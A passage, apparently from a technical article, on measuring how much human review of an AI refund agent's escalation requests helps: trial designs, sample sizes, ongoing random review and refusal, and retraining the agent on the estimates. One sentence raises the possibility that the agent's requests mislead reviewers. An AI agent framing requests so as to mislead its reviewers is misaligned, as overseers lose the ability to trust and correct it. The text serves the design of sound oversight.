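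*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) lists several designs for trials of this kind. An operator with many separate teams can assign each one to a high or low load for the whole trial. With few teams, a crossover design is more efficient, because each team works under both loads in random order and the analyst compares that team's results under the two loads. In a stepped-wedge design, every team starts with the old rule and switches to the new one at a randomly chosen date. This suits an operator who plans to switch every team anyway, but the analyst must separate the effect of the switch from other changes over time.

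Teams need separate queues, or a backlog in one will affect the others. Backlogs and staff fatigue can also carry over from one shift to the next, so the analyst may need to leave a gap between loads.

These designs need more cases than designs that randomise individual cases, because cases in the same shift share reviewers and conditions. If each shift has m cases and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, the trial needs about 1 + (m − 1) × ρ times as many cases. With 100 refunds per shift and a correlation of only 0.02, that is about three times as many refunds.

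### Keeping a random check running

A single trial can't show whether its estimate will survive the next update, so an operator should keep some randomisation in ordinary service:

1. Refuse a small random share of requests, say 5%, and review a random 2% of the steps where the agent doesn't ask. Exclude steps that are too dangerous to go without review.
2. Before each model change, run the new version on saved cases to see what it asks about, and use the reweighting formula to predict the gain from its requests.
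3. After the change, estimate the gain again, using only data from the new version.
4. Compare the observed gain with the prediction, overall and for each kind of case.

If the refund agent makes 300 requests a day, refusing 5% of them for ten days gives a margin of error of about 0.08 and loses about 30 correct decisions. That margin is small enough to detect a fall in the effect from 0.202 to 0.086, but not to 0.162. Refusing 20% would halve the margin but lose about 120 correct decisions. A sensible compromise is to refuse more requests just after an update and fewer once the estimates have settled.

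When the observed gain from review differs from the predicted gain, the pattern of differences can suggest a cause. A gap that appears only on busy shifts suggests that reviewers are overloaded. If the gap appears with a new version of the agent at every level of load, the agent's requests or its own ability have probably changed. If imposed reviews give the predicted gain but requested ones on similar cases don't, the agent's questions may be misleading reviewers.

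### Training the agent on the estimates

An operator may then train the agent to ask where the estimated gain is largest. If the training worked perfectly in the refund example, the agent might ask about all 200 refunds with an inconsistent story and no others. Those 200 reviews would add 60 correct decisions, about as many as the original agent's 300 did. But the effect of review would now be 0.30 among requests and about 0.03 among the rest, so the old estimate of 0.202 would no longer describe the agent's requests. Because every refund with an inconsistent story would go to review, the operator would need random refusals to learn whether a later version of the agent could handle them alone.

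Training can also change which cases the agent reports low confidence in. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that after a model learned to state calibrated confidence, most of its errors came with low confidence instead of high. An estimate of how much review helps low-confidence cases would therefore cover different cases if it were made before that training rather than after.

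Training on a confounded estimate is worse because it can remove the evidence of the mistake. An agent trained on the refund log with no column for doubt would stop asking about hard refunds. The new log would then contain no reviewed hard refunds to reveal the mistake, unless the operator kept reviewing some refunds at random. Reviewing a random 2% of 10,000 refunds would cover about 80 hard ones, enough to estimate the gain at 0.20 with a margin of error of 0.10.
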